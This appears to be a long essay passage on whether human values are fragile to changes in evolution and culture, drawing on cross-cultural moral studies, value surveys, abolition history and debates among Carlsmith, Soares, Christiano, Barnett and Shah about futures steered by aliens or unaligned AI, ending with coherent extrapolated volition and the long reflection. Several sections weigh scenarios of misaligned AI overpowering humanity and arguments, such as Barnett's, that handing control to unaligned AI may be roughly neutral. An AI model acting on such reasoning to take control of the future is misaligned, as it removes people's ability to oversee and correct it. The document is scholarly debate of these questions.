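Two societies can behave differently while valuing the same things. The Greek historian Herodotus told how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They refused at any price. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead, what would persuade them to burn them, as the Greeks did, and they were just as horrified. Both peoples wanted to honour their parents, but they had different customs for doing so.

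Beliefs about facts can have a similar effect. Someone who thinks that an animal may be a reborn relative has a reason to refuse meat, even if they care about relatives no more than their meat-eating neighbour does. New information could remove this disagreement, but it might not remove a difference in priorities, such as whether family or the community comes first. A modest change in priorities can do far less harm than a missing value, so it matters which kind of difference culture usually produces.

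In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for societies that reject basic rules of cooperation. They tested seven rules: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, respect your superiors, divide disputed resources fairly and respect other people's property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world and read 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers recorded whether each paragraph described any of these behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, then independently coded the relevant paragraphs.

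Of the 962 moral judgements found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open stealing as a sign of dominance, but seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed that they approved of respecting property.

| Rule | Share of the 60 societies with evidence that people approve of it |
|---|---|
| Respect property | 90% |
| Help your family | 78% |
| Help your group | 73% |
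| Return favours | 72% |
| Respect superiors | 58% |
| Be brave | 53% |
| Divide disputed resources fairly | 15% |

Curry and colleagues counted fairness only when dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing. They also tended to find more of the rules in societies that anthropologists had written more about. So the low figure for fairness doesn't mean that 85% of societies rejected it.

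These results are good evidence that cultures rarely reverse the basic rules of cooperation, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how to apply them. The readers counted even a mention of "property rights" as approval, and they couldn't measure how strongly people held each value. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the opposite. It also seemed to them that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some societies, while others cared more about keeping the group together.

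Societies also differed in who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholding society and one that had abolished slavery could therefore both count as respecting property, even though few differences between societies matter more to the people who live in them.

In comments published with the study, other scholars questioned its choice of rules. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, and thought that hitting someone without provocation might be a more basic wrong than breaking any of the seven rules. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly argues that the theory behind the study neglects disgust and ideas of purity. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker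 thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split. So even within one culture, people can endorse fairness and still disagree about what it requires.

#### Dividing money with a stranger

Experiments with real money can measure how strongly people act on a norm. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2005) describes games that researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In one of them, the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner. Both keep their shares if the partner accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything.

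In the ultimatum game, a purely selfish partner would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. No society consistently fitted this prediction. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. An individual's wealth, age or sex did not consistently explain their behaviour.

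The games probably exaggerate how much values differ, because people brought local expectations to them. Some Au and Gnau people refused offers of more than half in Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift can create an unwelcome obligation. In another game, players contributed to a shared fund. The Orma of Kenya compared it to their custom of collecting money for schools and roads, and they gave generously.

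Suppose, for illustration, that an offer reflects only how much weight people give to a stranger, and that the two shares combine like the goods in the two-good example. A split that gives the stranger 26% then loses about 12% of the value, and one that gives 58% loses about 1%. The difference is substantial, but both losses are far smaller than the 100% lost if the stranger gets nothing.

### Forty years of surveys

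The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morals since 1981. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) used the survey's first three rounds, which covered 65 societies. Inglehart and Baker found that values shifted greatly as economies developed, but that countries with different religious histories still had distinct values.

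In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) asked whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected in seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average and measured how widely the averages were spread.

The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The gap grew mostly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

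Two societies can change in the same direction while the gap between them grows. In Canada, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 about two decades later. In Hong Kong it rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both places became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half because Canada changed faster. Australia and Pakistan, by contrast, moved in opposite directions on obedience. The share of Australians who named it as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis who did rose from 32% to 49%.

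These figures show that values can change a lot within a lifetime. But the average change across all 40 questions was much smaller. A typical country's distance from the world median grew by about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson and Medvedev also found that the divergence had slowed. Among 33 countries with data from three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

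The survey doesn't separate values from beliefs. Someone may call divorce unjustifiable because they value personal freedom less than others do, or because they think divorce does more harm to children. The questions whose answers changed most also don't cover the losses Yudkowsky feared. A Pakistani and an Australian may disagree about divorce even though both would hate to live the same day forever.

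#### Whether small changes add up

Forty years of small changes could be harmless or could be the start of a much larger change, depending on whether anything reverses them. In the two-good example, suppose a society starts with equal weights and each generation shifts them at random by a typical amount of 0.02. If nothing reverses these shifts, after 100 generations (roughly 2,500 years) the weights will typically be about 0.2 from where they started. The average loss is then about 8%, and it keeps growing. But if something reverses a tenth of the accumulated shift in each generation, the typical distance stays below 0.05 and the average loss stays at about 0.4%.

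These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't judge how dangerous value drift is from the rate of change alone. Both societies change by the same random amount in each generation. The surveys cover less than two generations, which is too short a time to distinguish slow wandering from movement around a stable centre. The recent slowdown in divergence is consistent with a pull towards the centre, but it could have many other causes.

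Shared biology and competition between cultures could both supply some of that pull. Hanson worries that competition now supplies less of it, a problem he calls cultural drift. In the past, many small cultures competed, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. He thinks that there are now fewer independent cultures, that wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes, and that their norms change faster. He points to low birth rates as a sign that something has gone wrong. His account doesn't fit neatly with the surveys, in which countries have moved apart on many values, but convergence within regions could still leave fewer distinct cultures to compete.

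Hanson is concerned with whether a culture can survive, which isn't the same as whether it is good. A return to stronger competition might raise birth rates but also bring back customs that most people now consider cruel.

### Could slavery have survived?

The abolition of slavery is a useful test because the change was large and most people now regard it as a great improvement. William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition may well have been contingent, meaning that it might not have happened if history had gone somewhat differently. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and few people had called for ending it everywhere. The organised campaign against it grew largely out of the work of the Quakers, a small religious group, in 18th-century Britain and North America.

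MacAskill points out that slavery was still very profitable when Britain acted against it, which counts against the rival explanation that it would have ended anyway because it was no longer profitable. After Parliament voted in 1833 to free most of the enslaved people in the empire, the government paid their owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's 60-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year.

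MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British antislavery movement might easily never have happened. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it. Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this by making the British anxious about their empire's moral standing and more receptive to opponents of slavery. If he is right, a different settlement with the American colonies could have delayed or prevented the campaign.

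In *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), the philosopher Joshua Cohen offered a reason to expect convergence. Enslaved people have basic interests in their own wellbeing, independence and dignity, and slavery violates all of these. They therefore resist wherever slavery exists, by working slowly, escaping or rebelling, and their owners have to spend heavily on force. This puts slave societies at a disadvantage in conflicts with other societies. Cohen concluded that the injustice of slavery helps explain why it ended.

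The revolution in Haiti supports his argument. Enslaved people there rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom before any abolition campaign in London had succeeded. But people had resisted slavery for thousands of years, usually without ending it, so resistance alone can't explain why abolition came when it did. A modern economy doesn't rule out forced labour either. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on a vast scale in the 20th century.

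The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that the rejection of slavery is part of a wider pattern. Over the centuries, societies have also turned against torture and wars of conquest and come to support democracy and equal rights for women. He thinks the best explanation for so many changes in the same direction is that people are gradually discovering moral truths.

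The societies weren't independent, which weakens this evidence. Britain used treaties and its navy to push other countries to give up the slave trade. The survey results also only partly fit Huemer's pattern. Canada and Hong Kong both became more liberal on homosexuality, but Pakistan moved away from Australia on obedience.

MacAskill and Cohen may disagree less than they seem to. If, to use an invented figure, a society that allows slavery had a 20% chance of permanently abolishing it in each century, abolition in any given century would be unlikely, but the chance of it happening within ten centuries would be about 89%. The history of the British campaign is good evidence that the date of abolition was contingent, but weaker evidence that slavery would have lasted forever without the campaign.

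Even one more century of slavery would have been a catastrophe for the people who lived and died under it. But it would have had little effect on the total value of a very long future, unless someone had gained the power to make that era's values permanent before abolition.

### Rerunning a music chart

Nobody can rerun the 18th century without the Quakers, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reran a much smaller cultural process. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

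When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one group that could see the counts and 40th in another. Still, the songs that the independent group ranked highest rarely did badly, and those it ranked lowest rarely did well.

The researchers set up every world the same way, so these differences came from chance and imitation. Cultures might also diverge from the same starting conditions, as Lenski's bacteria did.

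The experiment measured taste, not morals, and nobody suffered if a good song failed. Some customs, such as whether to cremate or bury the dead, may be like the songs in the middle of the ranking, which could end up almost anywhere. Slavery is less like them, because the people it harms have a strong reason to oppose it whatever their neighbours think.

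## How much would we value a future steered by someone else's values?

Suppose a different course of evolution or culture had produced people, or other creatures, with values unlike ours, and they controlled the whole future. The process loss depends on how likely each set of values was to emerge and how much the future would be worth to us under it. Experiments that replay bacterial evolution, studies of apes and surveys of people's values help us estimate the likelihoods. To estimate the worth, we have to imagine each future and judge it by our own reference values.

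We could value a future steered by someone else's values for three separate reasons. Their values may resemble ours. We may want them to get what they want even though we don't want it ourselves, as you might be pleased that a stranger will enjoy living in your old house even if you dislike her taste. Or, if there are moral truths, they may discover the same ones that we would. People who disagree about the value of a future steered by aliens or AI often have different reasons in mind.

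### Are other people close enough?

Other people's values are the closest alternative to your own. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the argument that value is fragile, if it gives us reason to distrust AI, also gives us reason to distrust most humans. The "atheism" in the title refers to a lack of trust. Yudkowsky doesn't trust machines to steer the future but has some trust in humans, whereas a deeper atheist would trust only himself.

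Two value functions that agree about ordinary options may be unrelated across the much wider and stranger range of options open to a very powerful agent. If so, knowing that a world is the best possible by one function gives us no information about its score on the other. We should expect it to be about as good by the second function as a random arrangement of matter, which is close to worthless. Carlsmith calls this argument "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, and says that it isn't airtight.

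The argument applies to people as well as machines. Yudkowsky once wrote that if you began to alter an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. Two people's ideas of happiness surely differ by at least a few bytes. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians who reflect carefully and split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Each group might then think the others had wasted the universe.

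People already disagree about what would make a future good. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with bliss inside experience machines. Yudkowsky used both as examples of a ruined future. If these friends kept their views after reflection, they would be little better than paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

Carlsmith borrows an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared moral systems to train lines that share the same stations in the city centre and end on opposite sides of the map. People with different moral systems agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, because people built all of these systems to fit the same familiar cases. At the extremes, a utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing praises inside giant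 cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith's sharpest example compares two very similar theories. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian would empty it. The classical utilitarian would lose everything they hoped for in an empty universe, but a strict negative utilitarian should find a universe of pure bliss just as good as an empty one, because it contains no suffering. So how much value survives can depend on which of two people is in charge, even though the distance between their values is the same in both directions.

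The argument can also apply to your own future self. Reading a book or falling in love may shift your values slightly, so by this reasoning you could trust only the person you are at this moment. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why small differences between people are tolerable when similar differences between people and AIs are not.

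### Four replies

One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky's version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Soares at MIRI, predicted that such a process would reach the same answers whether it started from his brain alone or from everyone's, partly because he would probably choose to take everyone else's brain into account.

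Carlsmith calls such convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also points out that it is hard to reconcile with a common argument about AI. Yudkowsky says that experience corrects false beliefs but not goals, so a mind that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any goals. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to be messy minds whose final goals depend on the details of how they sort themselves out, a description that Carlsmith thinks also fits people rather well.

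The history of ethics partly supports this reply. Curry and colleagues found the same basic rules of cooperation in societies around the world, and many societies have turned against slavery. But hedonists and their critics still disagree after more than two thousand years of reflection, and a ruler of galaxies would have to settle the kind of question that divides them.

Another reply is that selfish desires take few resources to satisfy. A dictator who kept an entire galaxy for himself would use only one of the 20 billion that Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity could affect, and could leave the rest to his more generous ideals. Bensinger expects his own selfish desires to run out almost immediately. Carlsmith answers that this too is a convenient assumption, and that if human desires can be satisfied this way, perhaps an AI's can as well. Selfishness is also not the only problem, because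 almost all the value would then depend on the dictator's ideals, and two generous people may have incompatible ideals.

One can also doubt that the options scoring highest by another agent's values would score poorly by ours. Suppose an agent picks the best of a million options by its own values, and its scores have a correlation of 0.9 with ours. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the relationship between them is the same across the whole range, on average we get 90% of the improvement over a typical option that we would have got by choosing for ourselves. With a correlation of 0.5, we get half. These shares would be the same with a billion options, so in this model a more powerful search does no extra harm.

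The argument therefore works only if the relationship breaks down among the extreme options, as it does when a proxy has a narrow spike at a terrible world. Carlsmith says the argument's supporters need to explain much more about when and why this happens. I think this is the best of the replies because it turns a sweeping claim about all differences into a question about particular ones. A difference in taste between two people may never matter much, but a disagreement about whether false bliss is worth anything could matter enormously once somebody can produce it on a vast scale. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would steer the future to something far better than paperclips.

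People have never needed identical values to live together. Because of laws, incentives and limits on power, we rarely find out what our neighbours would do with absolute power. Carlsmith suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone with that much control. Sharing control doesn't guarantee a good result, though, since, as he points out, a world shared by staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers may not be much better than one full of paperclips.

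A commenter on his essay warned against the opposite mistake of thinking that every additional agent with different values makes us worse off. If that were true, we should each prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, because each of us would have a larger share of power. The commenter doubted that even a selfish person would be better off in the smaller world.

### Evolved aliens

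In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares sorted possible futures into seven categories and guessed how likely each would be under different rulers. His categories fit the scale used so far because he also treats an empty universe as the point between good and bad. The estimates are his own judgement, and he called them rough, unstable and off the cuff.

He considered humans with a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want, humans who somehow never build one, a random alien species with its own well-aligned superintelligence, and a misaligned AI built by humans. The table gives his estimates for humans without superintelligence, converted from the odds he published.

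| Category | What the future is like | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | It loses at least 5% of its potential value, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations | 15% |
| Pretty Good | It is at least as good as filling reachable space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% |
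| Conscious Meh | It is less good than that but no worse than an empty universe, and has a lot of conscious experience | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | It falls in the same range but has little or no experience | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% |

These figures look gloomy because Soares expected humans without superintelligence to lose control eventually. He gave a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would do so, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. If nobody ever disturbed them, he put the chance of a pretty good future or better at 80% or more.

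The same figures imply that a random alien species with superintelligence would have, as a rough estimate, slightly less than an even chance of producing a future that Soares considers at least pretty good. In the table, the total chance of such a future is about 39%. Humans who keep control account for about 16 percentage points of this, and Soares expected almost nothing good from misaligned AI. The remaining 23 points must come almost entirely from cases in which evolved aliens take over, which have a 50% chance of happening.

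Of the cases he compared, Soares expected humans with an aligned superintelligence to do by far the best. He guessed that value would drop by a large factor at each step from there to humans without superintelligence, then to random aliens, and then to misaligned AI. When a reader complained that the aligned case was good by definition, Bensinger more or less agreed, and said he had included it partly to expose differences in how people use words such as "good". Soares expected misaligned AI to produce a wasteland of tiny, pointless structures. He was about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

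Soares ranked a future steered by aliens above one steered by AI because evolution shaped both aliens and us, so some of their values should overlap with ours. Overlap can also be dangerous, because an alien that enjoys cruelty might create pain for its own sake, while an agent with no interest in pain will not. He therefore expected both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, though he thought dystopias would be fairly rare.

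Much depends on how common consciousness is. Soares leaned towards thinking that few advanced species have it, at odds of two or three to one, and he put the chance that his understanding of the subject contained huge mistakes at about one in four. To show that a powerful optimiser needn't have a mind, he described a time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. But evolution can't reset the universe, so the example is little evidence of what evolution tends to produce. If octopuses, whose large brains evolved separately from ours, are conscious, then consciousness probably arose at least twice on Earth, which would be some evidence that Soares was too pessimistic.

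Soares found it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of unconscious evolved aliens to an empty one. This is surprising when compared with Yudkowsky's third mind, which made discoveries that nobody experienced. Soares thought such aliens could have an amazing history and be fascinating to talk to. If so, part of their worth would come from our meeting them, which couldn't happen if they had replaced us.

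Soares wants other species to flourish even if they don't want the same for us. He said he would still be charmed by ant-like aliens who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses. But he doesn't think every wish deserves equal support. If the aliens were about to wipe out a weaker species, he would want humans to protect it. He calls this broad concern for other minds a human value, one that aliens may not have. So someone who wants every species to thrive still has a reason to care which species is in charge.

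In 2009, a commenter on *Value is Fragile* asked why successors resembling octopuses should matter less to us than descendants of our own who had changed just as much. If all that counts is how closely their values resemble ours, they shouldn't. Some people may care about descent for its own sake, as parents care about their own children. A better answer is that our descendants might have changed for reasons that each generation could examine and accept, so their values might be what ours would have become on reflection. But if the change was value drift that nobody chose, this answer doesn't apply, and the octopuses and the descendants seem to matter equally to us.

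### A civilisation in a computer

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether any unaligned AI would be an acceptable successor to humanity. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and he thought that building an aligned AI was by far the most likely way to get a good outcome.

Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI's. He was mostly asking about the stars and galaxies, leaving aside what would happen to the people on Earth.

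Christiano separated the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish, so that we ought to treat it well, from the question of whether we would be glad to see it bring about what it wants. People who argue that a conscious AI deserves kindness may slip into thinking that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. He thought the long-run future depends mainly on what the AI wants. He also worried that companies would learn to build AIs that seem lovable, which would make it harder to keep the two questions apart.

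Many people think of AIs as humanity's children and expect them to spread through space making strange art of their own. Christiano thought it just as reasonable to compare them to companies and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some equivalent of profit. He didn't think either comparison was at all accurate.

He described a deliberately implausible plan to show that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. People simulate Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. Its members live in computers, so they could think much faster than we do and would be safe from ecological disaster, which might make it easier for them to build AI safely.

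If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its planet and get a new one inside another's computer. Christiano thought this swap would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping its old one, so the people running the simulation would first have to test whether the simulated civilisation would make the same offer to others. He added that we can't rule out being inside such a test ourselves, which gives even a selfish person some reason to be generous.

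He also appealed to the golden rule. If we would want aliens to take a risk for our sake, perhaps we should take one for theirs. This is a reason to value others getting what they want. By contrast, part of the swap's benefit is that civilisations elsewhere may hand control to beings like us, which would make the trade worthwhile even if we thought the aliens' own future was rather poor.

Christiano is one of the few people to have asked almost exactly the question that process fragility raises. He asked whether small changes to the simulation would matter, such as making its planets 10% smaller than real ones or nudging some of the random events in evolution to favour life. His weak intuition was that such details shouldn't make a big moral difference, but the history of Lenski's bacteria shows that small differences can have lasting effects.

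The most serious objection to the plan is that nobody could run the test reliably. Whether a civilisation is generous depends partly on how it would treat the civilisations it simulates, which depends on how those would treat others, and so on. We also couldn't simulate every stage in full, because a perfect copy of a civilisation with huge computers would need computers at least as large. One critic thought predicting an alien society might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution could also try out thousands of situations and ask some of the aliens for help.

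Another commenter suggested that an unaligned AI is valuable only when it turns out to be aligned. On this view, we would hand over control because the tests had shown that the civilisation was kind, and kindness is one of our own values. This seems right about the tests, but a civilisation could be kind without sharing our tastes, institutions or idea of a good life, and Christiano's golden rule requires only kindness.

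When pressed, he guessed that the moral value of unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to build an aligned one. He said that further thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He would still choose an aligned AI over one that was probably a good successor, because giving up control can't be undone, and people who keep it can go on thinking and hand it over later.

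### AI trained on human writing

Christiano had to imagine an evolved, kind civilisation, but others think the AIs we are likely to build could be good successors without any such plan. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, gives unaligned AIs about the same moral value as humans. He thinks they will probably be conscious, since on many views consciousness depends on physical processes that a machine could also have. He also expects them to share most of our social and moral concepts, because their developers will train them on human writing. He therefore sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than we do.

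Both of his reasons support treating AIs well, but they give weaker support to letting AIs run the universe, for the reason Christiano gave. We think every citizen deserves life and liberty, yet very few would make good absolute rulers. An AI can also share our concepts without sharing our values, just as a con artist can understand what her victim loves. Barnett accepts this possibility.

In a longer essay, Barnett did judge the future as a whole, using total utilitarianism, which adds up happiness or satisfied desires regardless of whose they are. A person who longs for a luxury wristwatch wants something no nobler than a paperclip, but may be happy to get it. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers could be happy in the same way. Barnett concluded that, by this standard, aligning AI with human wishes has unclear value and might be roughly neutral.

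Barnett also thought people are poor utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild nature, even though wild animals suffer in it, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. Humanity also seems to be choosing smaller populations with higher incomes over larger, poorer ones. AIs might care less about these things and fill the universe with far more happy minds. He still thought aligned AI would clearly be good for people alive today, because it would protect their lives and help them get what they want.

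His readers' best objection was that happiness produced by accident may be tiny compared with happiness produced on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that resources devoted to creating wonderful lives yield a thousand times as much value as the same resources used for ordinary purposes. A civilisation that devotes only 1% of its resources to wonderful lives then gets about ten times as much value from that 1% as from all the rest. The value of a future therefore depends mostly on whether anybody in charge is trying to create good lives, which a paperclip maker isn't. Christiano likewise told his own readers that even if the things an AI wants to build turn out to be conscious, he wouldn't expect much good from them unless someone was making their experiences good.

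Barnett answered that an AI making itself blissfully happy adds as much value as one making others blissfully happy. A total utilitarian would agree, but the AI would have to want bliss, and want it on an enormous scale. One critic expected AIs trained by current methods to want particular outcomes in the world rather than pleasant experiences for themselves.

Rohin Shah replied to Barnett with a toy model in which our moral concepts allow a million possible values and humanity holds a random thousand of them, including yours. An AI that keeps humanity's values and weights them equally gives yours a thousandth of the total weight. An AI with a new random thousand probably doesn't have yours, and on average gives it a millionth. By your own standards, keeping the existing values is therefore a thousand times better on average.

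Barnett asked whether the same model implies that we would place little value on a future steered by our grandchildren. The next generation's values will differ from ours too, and hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah replied that future people will share far more of our background than an AI will, so their values aren't a fresh random selection. Hanson had the same disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, but in Shah's model it becomes a question of how closely the next generation's values correlate with ours. If the next generation keeps 900 of the thousand values and replaces the others at random, your value has about a 90% chance of surviving.

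Barnett also doubted that caring about happiness is a lucky accident. He thought that the wish to create good experiences was simple, like the shape of a pyramid, which many civilisations could think of building. Shah thought that people come to care about happiness because they feel pleasure and pain themselves and respond to the feelings of others. He pointed out that in the usual method of training, the AI never receives its reward as something it could experience, because the training program uses the reward to adjust the network from outside. If he is right, an AI could understand the idea of happiness perfectly well and have no particular reason to promote it.

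Indifference could also leave the future worse than an empty one. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader warned that a superintelligence might build huge numbers of worker minds that can suffer, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Somebody who wants others to get what they want should count those workers' wishes as well as their ruler's. On that view, one satisfied AI ruling a trillion miserable workers would be a terrible result.

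### If moral truth is shared

The remaining hope is that other minds would discover what is truly good, whatever values they started with. Very different minds can agree on which numbers are prime, and perhaps they could agree on ethics too. If so, a change in evolution or culture might delay a good future without preventing it.

This hope requires that moral truth exists, that the other mind can discover it, and that the mind cares about it once it has. If each of these has a 50% chance given the ones before it, again using invented numbers, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%. Caring may be the hardest part, since an agent could learn that paperclips are worthless and keep making them. Soares doubts that any moral standard exists independent of minds, and adds that even if we found one written in the stars, that alone would give us no reason to adopt it.

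A writer in Forethought's newsletter favours devoting much of the universe to whatever is objectively valuable, and offers a less demanding account of moral truth. On many philosophical views, what is valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective. So if you know that a wiser version of you would want something, you already have a reason to bring it about, however odd it seems today. The writer adds that values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that the future is likely to fall well short of the best possible one by default, so a handover only has to do better than that default.

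This is a good argument for trusting our wiser selves, but it doesn't extend easily to anyone else. If value is whatever *we* would want after ideal reflection, then aliens who reflect ideally will discover what *they* would want, which we might find as unwelcome as the duties of Darwin's bee-people. Their reflection helps us only if it reaches the same conclusions as ours, and Carlsmith questioned whether human beings would converge even with each other.

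## Does it help to preserve a process of correction instead of a list of values?

People could pass on a way of revising values instead of a fixed list. If a list leaves out a value, a successor that follows the list will keep ignoring that value, but people who can still notice the omission can correct it. Passing on the means of revision therefore looks safer if the processes that produce values are more robust than any list. But it works only if the people making corrections stay in control and their corrections are improvements.

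### Working out what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, five years before *Value is Fragile*. He argued against giving an AI ten commandments or four great moral principles. He wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so even if programmers managed to copy ten of them, the AI would disregard the rest. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

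For illustration, Yudkowsky numbered the drives up to 245 and had each add its own amount to the total. Under the square-root rule from the ten-good example, an agent that spends its whole budget on ten of 245 goods gets about 20% of the attainable value. So a short list can lose most of the future's value by omitting many values, even if no single missing value is critical.

His alternative was to have the AI work out what people would want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A grants his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and described several steps for extending this idea to all of humanity:

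1. **Knowing more.** The AI predicts what each person would want if they had the relevant facts, as Fred would want box B.
2. **Thinking faster.** It predicts what they would conclude with more time and ability to think.
3. **Being the people they wish they were.** If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI predicts what he would want with less hatred.
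4. **Growing up together.** It predicts how people would influence each other, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. **Finding agreement.** It acts where these predicted wishes are clear and support each other. A strong, clear wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%.
6. **Revising the procedure.** It asks what procedure people would want instead of this one, and can replace itself with the answer.

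The last step makes this a process of correction. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers' design to be only a starting point, so that they didn't have to get everything right the first time. In a later blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the goal as combining the views that humanity might settle on after reflection, then writing new code to replace the AI.

He also wanted the AI to be cautious where it couldn't predict people's wishes. It would need more agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future than to rule one out. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it should fail visibly and harmlessly.

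The programmers would still have to make some moral choices at the start, such as whether the AI should seek agreement or give each person their own wish. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might turn it into something else. He preferred to start with a collective procedure because people could use it to adopt an individual one later, but could not easily switch from an individual procedure to a collective one.

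Deciding who should check the result is also hard. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But he thought any much better future would contain something that horrifies us. In his example, even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge from the present might therefore block moral progress, but without a judge, people might not notice if the procedure had gone wrong.

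### Taking time to decide

People could also do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It could then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, considering what sort of future would be best, and make irreversible choices only afterwards. Ord called this period the long reflection.

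The long reflection doesn't require anyone to trust a machine's prediction of what people would conclude, but it needs peace and patience for a very long time. One impatient group that settled other galaxies early could decide much of the future before everyone else had finished thinking. Hanson has objected that preventing this would take something like a world government, which might also suppress useful change. Values could also drift during the wait, so the people who eventually decided might have changed for reasons unrelated to good arguments.

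### Does reflection depend on where it starts?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries more that people don't know what their values are, especially in situations nobody has faced yet, than that those values are complex or fragile. Designers can't write down values they don't know, and a machine can't simply learn them either.

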